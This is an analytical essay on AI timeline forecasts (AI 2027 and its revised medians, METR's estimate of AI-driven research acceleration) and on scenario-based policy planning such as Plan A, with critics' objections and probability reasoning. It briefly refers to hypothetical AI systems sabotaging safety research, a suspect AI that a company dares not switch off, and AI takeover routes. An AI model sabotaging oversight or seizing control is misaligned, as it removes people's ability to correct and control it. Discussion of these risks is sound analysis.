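### The most likely year and the median year

The mode of a forecast is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened. The median can be later than the mode when long delays are possible. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI an 8 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 per cent thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is in 2029, when the running total passes 50 per cent. This forecaster thinks there is a 72 per cent chance that 2027 will end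 without superhuman AI.

When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, both later than the scenario's date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander told readers to think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". He explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and that changing the date would have been annoying.

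Many people nevertheless read the title as a firm prediction. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Newspapers including The Guardian and The Washington Post soon made a related mistake by comparing 2027 with the newer medians. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland (2026) corrected them but conceded that the team hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years, but measuring from 2027 made the delay look more like three and a half.

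In the table, "AGI" means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every mental task. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
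| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August figures assume companies go as fast as they technically can. The forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026, so anyone planning around a particular year should expect the forecasts to keep changing.

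### The forecast from 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post he wrote in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. In it, he correctly predicted that AI models would write out their reasoning, that companies would spend more computing power on each answer, that America would restrict chip exports to China, and that training a single model would cost $100 million.

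He also made mistakes. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected the export restrictions to come in mid-2024 and an AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that had not happened by April 2025. Alexander made this assessment while promoting AI 2027, so it isn't independent, although anyone can check the original post.

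Luck and selection make the record less impressive than it looks. If 100 people had written such forecasts and each had a 2 per cent chance of doing this well by luck, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one did. Still, getting several specific developments right is better evidence than getting one date right. Most of the successes concern technology and spending, while the propaganda prediction, which depended on how people would use the technology, failed. The later steps of AI 2027 depend much more on people's decisions.

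### The authors' grading

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with events. For each quantitative prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and $500 billion in October, six months after publication. By that simple comparison, reality moved at about a third of the predicted pace.

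They combined the multipliers and concluded in February that progress was at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Preliminary analysis in July raised the figure to about 75 per cent, and a new evaluation in August put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

The February results varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at almost exactly the pace the authors say their model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph they originally shared, which contained an error.

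The overall score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Individual predictions would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, but they considered averaging that way a worse measure. They graded themselves, chose the weights and judged qualitative predictions by whether these "seemed" right, but here they chose the less flattering average and published the underlying spreadsheet.

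Other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Survey respondents predicted a best score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, so the scenario's revenue forecast was better than theirs.

A multiplier also lets forecasters recalculate the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate in February was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

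### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The self-improvement loop depends on AI speeding up AI research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this speedup to be behind the scenario's pace, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Nine months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave them a reason to change their minds.

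METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. A combined index of benchmarks gave 1.9 times, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

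If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. They now all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such AI only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

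Reality can be behind the scenario on average but ahead on this one measure. The grades cover everything since April 2025, including company valuations and benchmark scores, while METR estimated how fast one company's models were improving recently.

To double the rate at which AI capabilities grow, AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through better software and more computing power for training. If AI affects only the software, then software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up software threefold with the same computing power requires nine times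 (3²) as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra gets four to nine times. The requirement rises to perhaps ten times as the easier discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate had not changed, apart from one jump. Anthropic credited that jump, which came with the model Mythos Preview, to human research rather than AI assistance, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in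 late 2025.

There is also evidence that faster coding may not bring equally fast progress. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a reader's online list, argues that not knowing which changes to make holds organisations back more than slow programming does. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study, reported by Ars Technica in October 2026, in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

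### What early success says about later steps

An early prediction that comes true is evidence for a later step only if it would probably have failed had the later step been impossible. Suppose a reader gives a 30 per cent chance that the self-improvement loop is strong enough to produce superintelligence within about a year. Rapid revenue growth would be likely whether the loop was strong or weak. If the chance of such growth were 60 per cent with a strong loop and 50 per cent with a weak one, seeing it would raise the reader's estimate only to 34 per cent. The acceleration at Anthropic is more informative. If its chance were 60 per cent with a strong loop and 20 per cent with a weak one, seeing it would raise the same 30 per cent estimate to 56 per cent.

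Benchmark scores can be ambiguous in the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people may expect scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to arrive late, because they consider benchmarks weak evidence about it. Such a person could see every benchmark prediction in AI 2027 come true without expecting superintelligence any sooner.

The acceleration is very weak evidence about whether advanced AI would have its own goals, whether a committee would ignore warnings, or whether governments would hand over control. Suppose the same reader thinks a strong loop would lead to a takeover 25 per cent of the time. When their estimate for the loop rises from 30 to 56 per cent, the chance of a takeover by this route rises from 7.5 to 14 per cent, but the 25 per cent doesn't change. To revise that figure, the reader would need other evidence, such as AI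 systems sabotaging safety research or companies continuing after clear signs of sabotage, both of which happen in the story in 2027.

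## Does writing a plan out as a scenario expose its weaknesses?

After AI 2027, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project turned from forecasting to policy advice but kept the story format. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) explains why. The team thinks many proposals for handling advanced AI fail a test it calls scenario scrutiny, which is to write a detailed, believable story in which the proposal makes the world better. Unlike scenario planning, which explores what might happen, this test checks one particular plan.

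### Two questions and six weaknesses

The writer assumes that people adopt the proposal, then repeatedly asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. The world is in equilibrium if every actor is already doing what serves them best, given what the others are doing and the limits they face. If someone in the story would gain by acting differently, the writer must let them do so or explain why they don't.

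Suppose a government proposes to shorten drug trials by having regulators accept a blood marker as evidence that a drug works. Firms then seek approval for drugs that improve the marker. Some of these drugs might not make anyone healthier, but if they earn just as much money as drugs that do, firms have little reason to avoid them. The scenario's writer has to add something to the plan, such as follow-up studies and a power to withdraw approval.

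The AI Futures Project lists six weaknesses that the test can reveal.

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Applause lights, meaning appeals to values that nobody opposes | Someone calls for democratic, multinational development of AI but can't describe what that would involve. |
| Bad analogies | A government retrains displaced workers, as it did after earlier inventions, but AI can do the new jobs too. |
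| Unexamined consequences | America beats China to human-level AI and has no idea what to do with its one-year lead. |
| Optimistic assumptions and ignored incentives | Countries sign a safety agreement, and the writer forgets that they will look for ways out of it. |
| Inconsistencies | Two countries agree to a pause that relies on inspection technology nobody has built. |
| Missing what's important | A law makes AI companies liable for harm, but the danger comes from a company that dares not switch off a suspect AI because a rival is two months behind. |

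Some of these faults are visible without a story. For example, asking "who would vote, and on what?" is enough to expose an applause light. A story is more useful for finding problems with timing and with how actors react, because the writer has to put events in order and decide what each actor would do next.

One reader of the post objected to the equilibrium question, citing Donald Trump's tariffs as evidence that governments don't reliably follow their interests. The AI Futures Project accepts that people act from ignorance or fail to coordinate, but wants the writer to explain why they do. Giving the reason helps, but a plan that works only if a president stays calm still depends on a guess about that president's temper.

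### How much passing the test proves

The AI Futures Project claims that a believable scenario is necessary for a good proposal, not that it is sufficient. It compares the scenario to the blueprint and cost estimates that a building firm submits with a bid. A client shouldn't hire a firm just for submitting these documents, but can reasonably require them because they make unrealistic bids easier to spot.

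How well this test works depends on how many bad plans pass it. Suppose that 20 of 100 plans are good, and that a plan passes if authors can write a believable scenario for it. If 18 of the good plans and 48 of the 80 bad ones pass, 27 per cent of the plans that pass are good, compared with 6 per cent of those that fail. Failing is therefore a strong warning, while passing raises the chance that a plan is good only from 20 to 27 per cent. If only 16 of the bad plans passed, 53 per cent of the plans that passed would be good.

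People disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks it is not very hard to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome. MIRI has similarly warned about plausible-sounding success stories. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that designing a coherent scenario is very difficult, because ideas the team liked kept conflicting with other parts of its story. Both could be right, since contradictions are more likely to show in a long scenario with numbers than in a page of narrative. The long scenario is therefore a more demanding test, but it takes far more work to write.

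The AI Futures Project concedes four costs:

- Readers can't see which parts the writer is sure of or which parts matter, so they may argue over trivia. A story has no natural place for "with 38% probability".
- Busy officials can take in a list of principles faster than a narrative.
- Writers may become more confident while still confused about steps they skated over.
- Writers may fix on one future, although even their best guess may be unlikely.

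It recommends footnotes and supplements for the first problem, a short list of main ideas for the second, and outside reviewers for the third. For the fourth, which it describes as perhaps the biggest risk, it recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies that would work in many of them.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the team published a test of its own advice, a scenario called AI 2040: Plan A that had taken most of its time for a year (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *AI 2040*). In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but America and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Companies make their AI research public and train their models in data centres that both countries can inspect. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make more powerful AI safe, before superintelligence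 arrives in 2040.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes the plan's implementation as a recommendation and its effects as predictions. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *Plan A*, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals must behave believably. The team therefore has to explain why China would agree. Their explanation is that China shares some of America's fears about AI and, being behind, would welcome an enforced tie.

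This division affects which objections count against the plan. "Washington would never propose it" suggests that the plan won't happen, but doesn't show that it's bad. If "China would refuse" is right, one of the predictions is wrong and the plan fails.

The best-documented problem that the writing exposed was with verification. The team wanted America and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, naming the programme after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. This also changed what they wanted governments to do now.

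Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready, so work would have to start by 2027 or 2028 for a deal in 2029. Anyone who knows the history of arms control might have asked about inspections without writing a scenario, so the scenario's main contribution was probably the deadline.

The story also shows why the pause can't last indefinitely, a limit that a vaguer call to "slow down" would not include. The team estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. A government might secretly train dangerous AI on the rest, and the team calculates that this AI would take more than a decade to become powerful enough for a decisive advantage.

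### What the critics found

Several reviewers objected to the plan's political assumptions. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (Friedman) argues that a stress test can't just stipulate the political transformation the policy depends on. Friedman reports that individual members of the team give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. If the first range covers only adoption, the chance that governments adopt the plan and it lasts ten years without collapsing or being seriously impaired is about 2 to 8 per cent.

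The 48 per cent figure damages the recommendation more than the low chance of adoption does, because it applies to governments that follow the advice. That low chance matters mainly to campaigners deciding where to direct their effort. But the two are connected, because a deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and later presidents would need the same wisdom that the writers assumed one president would have.

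A reader of the launch announcement noticed that none of the scenario's alternatives explores a government takeover of the AI companies. If voters dislike these companies and officials think they are building something dangerous, the government has a strong incentive to take them over, and it has some legal power to do so. By the team's own standard, the omission is a weakness because no one in the scenario acts on that incentive.

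In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson examines what happens if the deal fails. The plan pauses improvements in AI software from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. The team estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI's self-improvement loop run about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the loop would therefore run about 5², or 25, times as fast as in 2030. In 2040, it would run about 5⁴, or 625, times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

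Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to deter cheating. Each country puts its data centres where the other can destroy them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Davidson doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If America cheated, China would have to attack American data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return, along with chip factories and robots on both sides. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side's reluctance to start such an exchange, whereas Plan A needs the injured side to be willing to start one.

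He suggests holding back the growth of computing power first and letting software improve slowly, though he isn't sure this is safer. The objection matters less if the alternative is very dangerous. If an unregulated race were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster loop could hardly make things worse, but if the risk were 10 per cent, Plan A might increase it.

Davidson raised the problem in comments on a draft, so the team knew about it. He could put numbers on it because the scenario specified what people would build and when. This is good evidence for writing plans out, although the criticism came from an outside reader and the team kept the design.

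*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a gap in a scene set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, and American regulators want to ban the technique. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees. The critic objects that international agreements normally include procedures for settling disputes, and that neither country would expose its economy to destruction without them. "Bargain" is a filler term at a step on which the whole deal depends. A member of the scenario team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better proposal, and still thought their version was better than no deal.

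Critics also questioned the economic forecasts. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak, which makes him wonder about the policy advice too. In the scenario, a payment to every American rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, an eightfold increase each year. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the growth forecasts are too optimistic but that the plan would still work without them. That seems right for inspections, which don't require rapid growth, but it is less clear for public support, since voters might tire of the restrictions sooner if the promised money arrived late.

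Mowshowitz also reports a complaint from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that readers can't tell which events the team wants and which it included for realism. For example, the scenario hands power to AI in 2040, but Ngo wants this to happen more slowly, and Mowshowitz says the team does too. Alexander says that the leap to superintelligence soon afterwards is there only "for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if safety requires it, so the year in the title is partly a storytelling choice. MIRI's Max Harms had said of AI 2027's slowdown ending that exercises in hope are good but need to be flagged. The team flagged Plan A as a recommendation, but conceded to Krier that it wished it had separated facts from wishes better.

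The detail also didn't prevent arguments about what the plan says. The team accused Krier of misrepresenting it in many places, but some readers of the team's reply thought several of the alleged misrepresentations were ordinary disagreements.

### Do critics owe a rival scenario?

The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare Plan A with existing plans rather than with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody makes hard choices. Alexander calls the plan a floor and wants voters to demand something at least as good from politicians. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, also wants critics to present a stronger competing vision. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo said that people with no plan should do the same exercise, because "we'll muddle through" is also a claim about what will happen.

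Krier thinks muddling through is best, except for a few risks such as engineered diseases. He believes societies learn by trial and error and that a grand plan fixes too much in advance. The team answers that Plan A leaves ten more years for trial and error. But Krier's position also implies something about what a government should do when a company is suspicious of its AI and a rival is close behind. He could be asked to spell that out in a paragraph.

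Others worry that the challenge makes criticism too much work. On LessWrong, one participant objected to asking people for a whole scenario when they dispute only part of one, and another warned that the pressure might drive away useful critics. Defenders replied that detailed forecasts are rare and valuable, and that people who write them have earned the right to ask others to do some of the same work.

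The building analogy suggests that critics need to describe an alternative only when they claim it would be better. An engineer can show that a column will buckle without submitting a new design. Similarly, Davidson's calculation about computing power would count even if he had offered no alternative, but his claim that slowing hardware might be safer needs a description of how that would work. The description can be short, since the AI Futures Project itself says that a one-page scenario is better than nothing.

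Other forecasters decline to write scenarios because they see the future as a spread of possibilities that becomes harder to map with each year, and they fear that one detailed path would suggest confidence they don't have. People who favor scenarios answer that they see a spread too, and that writing out one path from it makes hidden assumptions easier to find. Forecasters who still decline can help by giving conditional estimates, such as how many displaced workers would have new jobs by 2035 if AI could do all office work in 2032.

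Vitalik Buterin thinks the two sides disagree mainly about how powerful AI will become and how soon. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he proposes that they agree in advance on events that would make a slowdown more acceptable, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. This would take critics much less work than writing a scenario, but Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since people have ignored earlier warning signs.

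### Few actors and clear events

A story is easier to write when a few people make the important decisions. In Plan A, America and China negotiate, and Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Davidson shows how a third power would complicate this. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of America and some within reach of China. America alone could then no longer stop Europe, and Europe and China might cheat together. Going from two powers to five would raise the number of relationships to manage from one to ten. The mostly favourable review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the real future will be harder for people to understand than the scenario, as it usually is with science fiction.

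A scenario can describe gradual change. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a dated story in which companies take years to adopt AI and investment dries up. Asking about equilibrium suits an account like *Gradual Disempowerment*, which depends on firms and governments following their incentives. It suits that account better than asking "what happens next?", because in a slow decline the answer for any given month may be "not much".

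Small improvements are at a greater disadvantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a liability law has a 60 per cent chance of passing and would prevent a catastrophe in 4 per cent of the futures where it passes. A treaty has a 5 per cent chance of adoption and would prevent a catastrophe in 50 per cent of the futures where governments adopt it. The law prevents catastrophe in 2.4 per cent of all futures and the treaty in 2.5 per cent, so they are almost equally valuable. But the treaty's supporters can write a story in which it prevents the catastrophe, while a writer who adds the law to a typical future will see the same ending 96 times out of 100.

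The AI Futures Project recognises this, and says the test is most useful for grand plans. For a smaller policy, it suggests finding a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the default story to reach it. Writing more stories wouldn't remove the need for that estimate. If the liability law changed the ending in 4 per cent of futures, there would be a 44 per cent chance (0.96²⁰) that it changed none of 20 picked at random.

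## How much credibility should a vague argument lose, and is the loss the same on both sides?

In the drug example, the forecast that AI will halve approval times has a 20 per cent chance of being right, while the more detailed version with the blood marker has a 6 per cent chance. Yet critics often trust the shorter forecast less and ask its author to supply the steps. This can be reasonable even though the shorter forecast is more likely, because critics also care about how much a forecast tells them and whether anyone can check it.

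### Probability and content

A theory that can explain any behaviour gains no support when a new case fits it. The philosopher Karl Popper illustrates this in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962). He recalls describing a child's case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, whose theory centred on feelings of inferiority. The case didn't seem to fit the theory, but Adler explained it easily without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience. He noticed that Adler's theory could explain a man who pushed a child into the water to drown it, and equally well a man who died trying to save the child.

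Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun should look slightly out of place. Photographs of an eclipse in 1919 could have proved this wrong. Popper concluded that the more a theory rules out, the better it is, and he compared very vague predictions to a soothsayer's trick.

He knew that this preference goes against probability. In Popper's example, "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" has more content than "It will rain on Friday", but is less likely to be true. In symbols, where Ct is content and p is probability,

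Ct(a) ≤ Ct(a and b), while p(a) ≥ p(a and b)

Popper argued that if scientists aimed at high probability, they should say as little as possible. A simple measure of a forecast's content is the share of futures it rules out. Forecasting the halving alone rules out 80 per cent of futures, and adding the marker raises this to 94 per cent.

An author can gain or lose more credibility with a forecast that has more content. Suppose someone who expects the halving by 2040 also predicts that the average human trial will take less than four years by 2033. That prediction might have a 60 per cent chance of coming true if the halving is on its way and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. A reader who gave the halving a 20 per cent chance should raise that to 60 per cent if the prediction comes true and lower it to 10 per cent if it fails. If the author instead predicts only that drug firms will use more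 AI in 2033, the chances might be 99 per cent if the halving is on its way and 95 per cent if it isn't. Success would then move the reader from 20 to just under 21 per cent.

Vagueness prevents a claim from earning much credibility as events unfold, though it does not make the claim less likely to be true. It also lets an author switch from a weak claim to a stronger one. "AI will transform medicine" is close to certain if it means some large effect by 2100, but a politician who quotes it against a safety rule may need it to mean cures within ten years. Likewise, "AI could escape our control" might describe a program that deletes a company's files or a permanent takeover. In both cases, a reader who accepts the weaker claim still needs a reason to accept the stronger one.

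Popper wanted to distinguish science from other kinds of thought, but he didn't consider untestable ideas worthless. He thought nearly all scientific theories began as myths that people later made testable. An early warning or hope about AI can deserve attention for the same reason, though it doesn't yet have the support that a tested theory has.

### When a missing mechanism is evidence

If an argument for a claim turns out to have a gap, readers should usually return to the probability they would have given the claim without that argument. They have a reason to go lower only if the gap is itself evidence against the claim. It is when capable people have looked for a mechanism and not found one, and would have been more likely to find one if the claim were true.

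Take a claim with a prior probability, meaning its probability before the new evidence, of 20 per cent. Suppose that able advocates who try will produce a mechanism that survives criticism 70 per cent of the time if the claim is true. If it is false they still manage this 40 per cent of the time, because people can write convincing stories about things that won't happen. If they try and fail, the probability becomes

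(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.06 / 0.54

or about 11 per cent. If they succeed, it rises to about 30 per cent. These two changes depend on each other. A critic who would not raise their estimate at all for a good mechanism has no grounds for lowering it when nobody supplies one.

The table gives the result in other situations, again starting from 20 per cent.

| Situation | Chance of no surviving mechanism if the claim is true | If it is false | New probability |
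|---|---|---|---|
| Able advocates tried and failed | 30% | 60% | 11% |
| They tried and failed, but the mechanism would be hard to foresee | 50% | 60% | 17% |
| There is only a 10% chance that anyone able tried | 93% | 96% | 19.5% |
| Three groups tried independently, and all failed | 2.7% | 21.6% | 3% |

A missing mechanism lowers an argument's credibility by half a percentage point when probably nobody has tried to supply one. Scott Alexander gives a real case in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Early in the Covid pandemic, he writes, doctors found no study on whether the virus could spread between people, and reassured the public that there was no evidence that it could. There was also no evidence that it couldn't, because little research had been done.

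The three failures in the last row lower the estimate so much only because they are independent. If all three groups worked from the same books and failed at the same step, the second and third failures would lower the estimate only a little further.

Defenders of vague arguments often say that the mechanism would be hard to foresee, because a superintelligent AI would think of moves that people can't, or because nobody in 1882 could have listed the uses of electricity. This is a fair defence, but it limits what a detailed story can add as well as what a vague argument should lose. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, and thinks the chance that its author can offer a mechanism that survives criticism is 50 per cent if the claim is true and 40 per cent if it is false. The lack of such a mechanism then lowers the reader's estimate by 3 points, to 17 per cent, while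 having one raises it only to 24 per cent. An author who says that the details are unforeseeable therefore can't expect readers to find one detailed scenario very persuasive.

For AI takeover, the third row doesn't apply, since dozens of scenarios about loss of control have been published. The two sides disagree about whether any of them has survived criticism. On the hopeful side, economists and Amodei have worked hard on how AI could speed up growth and research, but far less effort seems to have gone into how people without jobs would receive an income. The missing mechanism there is therefore weaker evidence that no such arrangement is possible, though it does mean that nobody should treat the arrangement as settled.

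### Ruling scenarios out

Refuting every known account of how an outcome could happen does not show that the outcome is impossible. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) explains why, using the example of the Large Hadron Collider. Before the collider opened, some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group replied that there was no consistent physical account in which such black holes were stable and drew in matter. Betz, a philosopher, presumes that the collider is safe, but the group's argument is invalid as it stands, because there might be a consistent account that nobody has written down.

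The error can also enter when experts build a range of futures from their models' output. In 2001, the UN climate panel based its range for sea-level rise on climate models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. A larger rise was excluded only because nobody had shown it to be possible. Betz (2009), in *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?*, prefers to keep a scenario in the range until someone shows it can't happen.

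This rule keeps people from ignoring a danger just because they lack a model of it. For AI it would admit almost every scenario, including takeover, universal wealth and many stranger futures, so a government would still need rough probabilities to choose between them. Suppose a reader gives takeover a 20 per cent chance, with 14 points from routes people have described and 6 from routes nobody has thought of. If critics refuted every described route, the probability would fall to 6 / 86, or about 7 per cent, but not to zero.

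Betz would probably object to those figures, because he warns against drawing probabilities from experts with no proven skill on the question, and nobody has a record of predicting takeovers. The calculation is still useful for showing readers what follows from their own assumptions, as long as they don't mistake the result for a measurement.

Two of the other fallacies Betz describes concern hopeful scenarios. In 2011 the conservation group WWF published a scenario in which the world runs entirely on renewable energy by 2050, and called the goal achievable. The scenario showed that the goal was consistent with current knowledge under many favourable assumptions. It did not show that any government could make those assumptions true. Amodei's dream scenario for poor countries raises the same question of who could bring it about. Betz also warns against treating a measure as necessary because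 it appears in every successful scenario so far. If every published story in which humanity survives includes a treaty, the writers may not have thought of another way to survive.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises arguments about existential risk, sees a related problem that he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Pierson and Gibert discuss it in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. Researchers examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and mostly concluded that these are unlikely to kill everyone. People who expected an existential catastrophe then shifted more of their concern to future AI and biotechnology, where evidence is scarcest.

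Whether that is reasonable depends on what they know about the total. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent risk of extinction, with 4 points from causes that scientists can examine and 6 from AI. If independent evidence fixed the total at 10 per cent, ruling out the examined causes would raise AI's share from 6 points to 10. Without such evidence, the total drops to about 6 per cent. Thorstad makes this distinction himself, and thinks there is no independent evidence that the total is high.

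He also says that the failure of the more plausible stories should lower the estimate for AI. That follows if the stories share a source of error. A reader might think the group issuing the warnings is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. If a careful group's warning has a 40 per cent chance of being sound and an alarmist group's has a 5 per cent chance, a new warning has a 22.5 per cent chance. If four earlier warnings all prove unsound, the group is probably alarmist, and the chance that the new warning is sound falls to about 10 per cent.

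But Thorstad also credits effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good on the basis of evidence, with showing that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Many of them also warn about AI. People who publish findings that weaken their own case are less likely to be alarmist, so this part of the record supports a smaller reduction in credibility.

### Radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can see far enough ahead for any of these arguments to work. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he points out that no one at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, and calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility like all the others. He also argues that destruction is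 easier to describe than creation, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they talk. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", because the quiet period Americans have lived through is ending anyway and things cannot stay as they are.

Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that nobody has any idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but few people would find that reassuring.

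He considers three ways to repair the argument. One is to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have ended in disaster. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero. But a more intelligent human species has appeared about a dozen times, and by his account each wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100 per cent. Using a base rate therefore requires an argument for choosing one comparison over the other.

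Another repair is to count scenarios, so that if extinction is one of 100 possibilities, its chance is perhaps 1 per cent. Alexander replies that anyone can halve that figure by inventing 100 more ways for the aliens to be harmless. Unlikely scenarios can also add up to a large risk. If 100 futures had a 1 per cent chance each and AI killed everyone in 33 of them, the risk of extinction would be 33 per cent, which is Alexander's own estimate. The last repair is to treat anything unproven as having no chance at all, which is the mistake he attributes to the doctors.

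Alexander is right that uncertainty does not make a danger small. But his rule for total ignorance, that a statement nobody understands should get a probability of 50 per cent, doesn't help much. Applied separately to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will do neither", it gives probabilities that add up to 150 per cent. He uses the rule mainly to show that anyone who gives a lower probability needs a specific argument for it, but anyone who gives a higher one needs an argument too.

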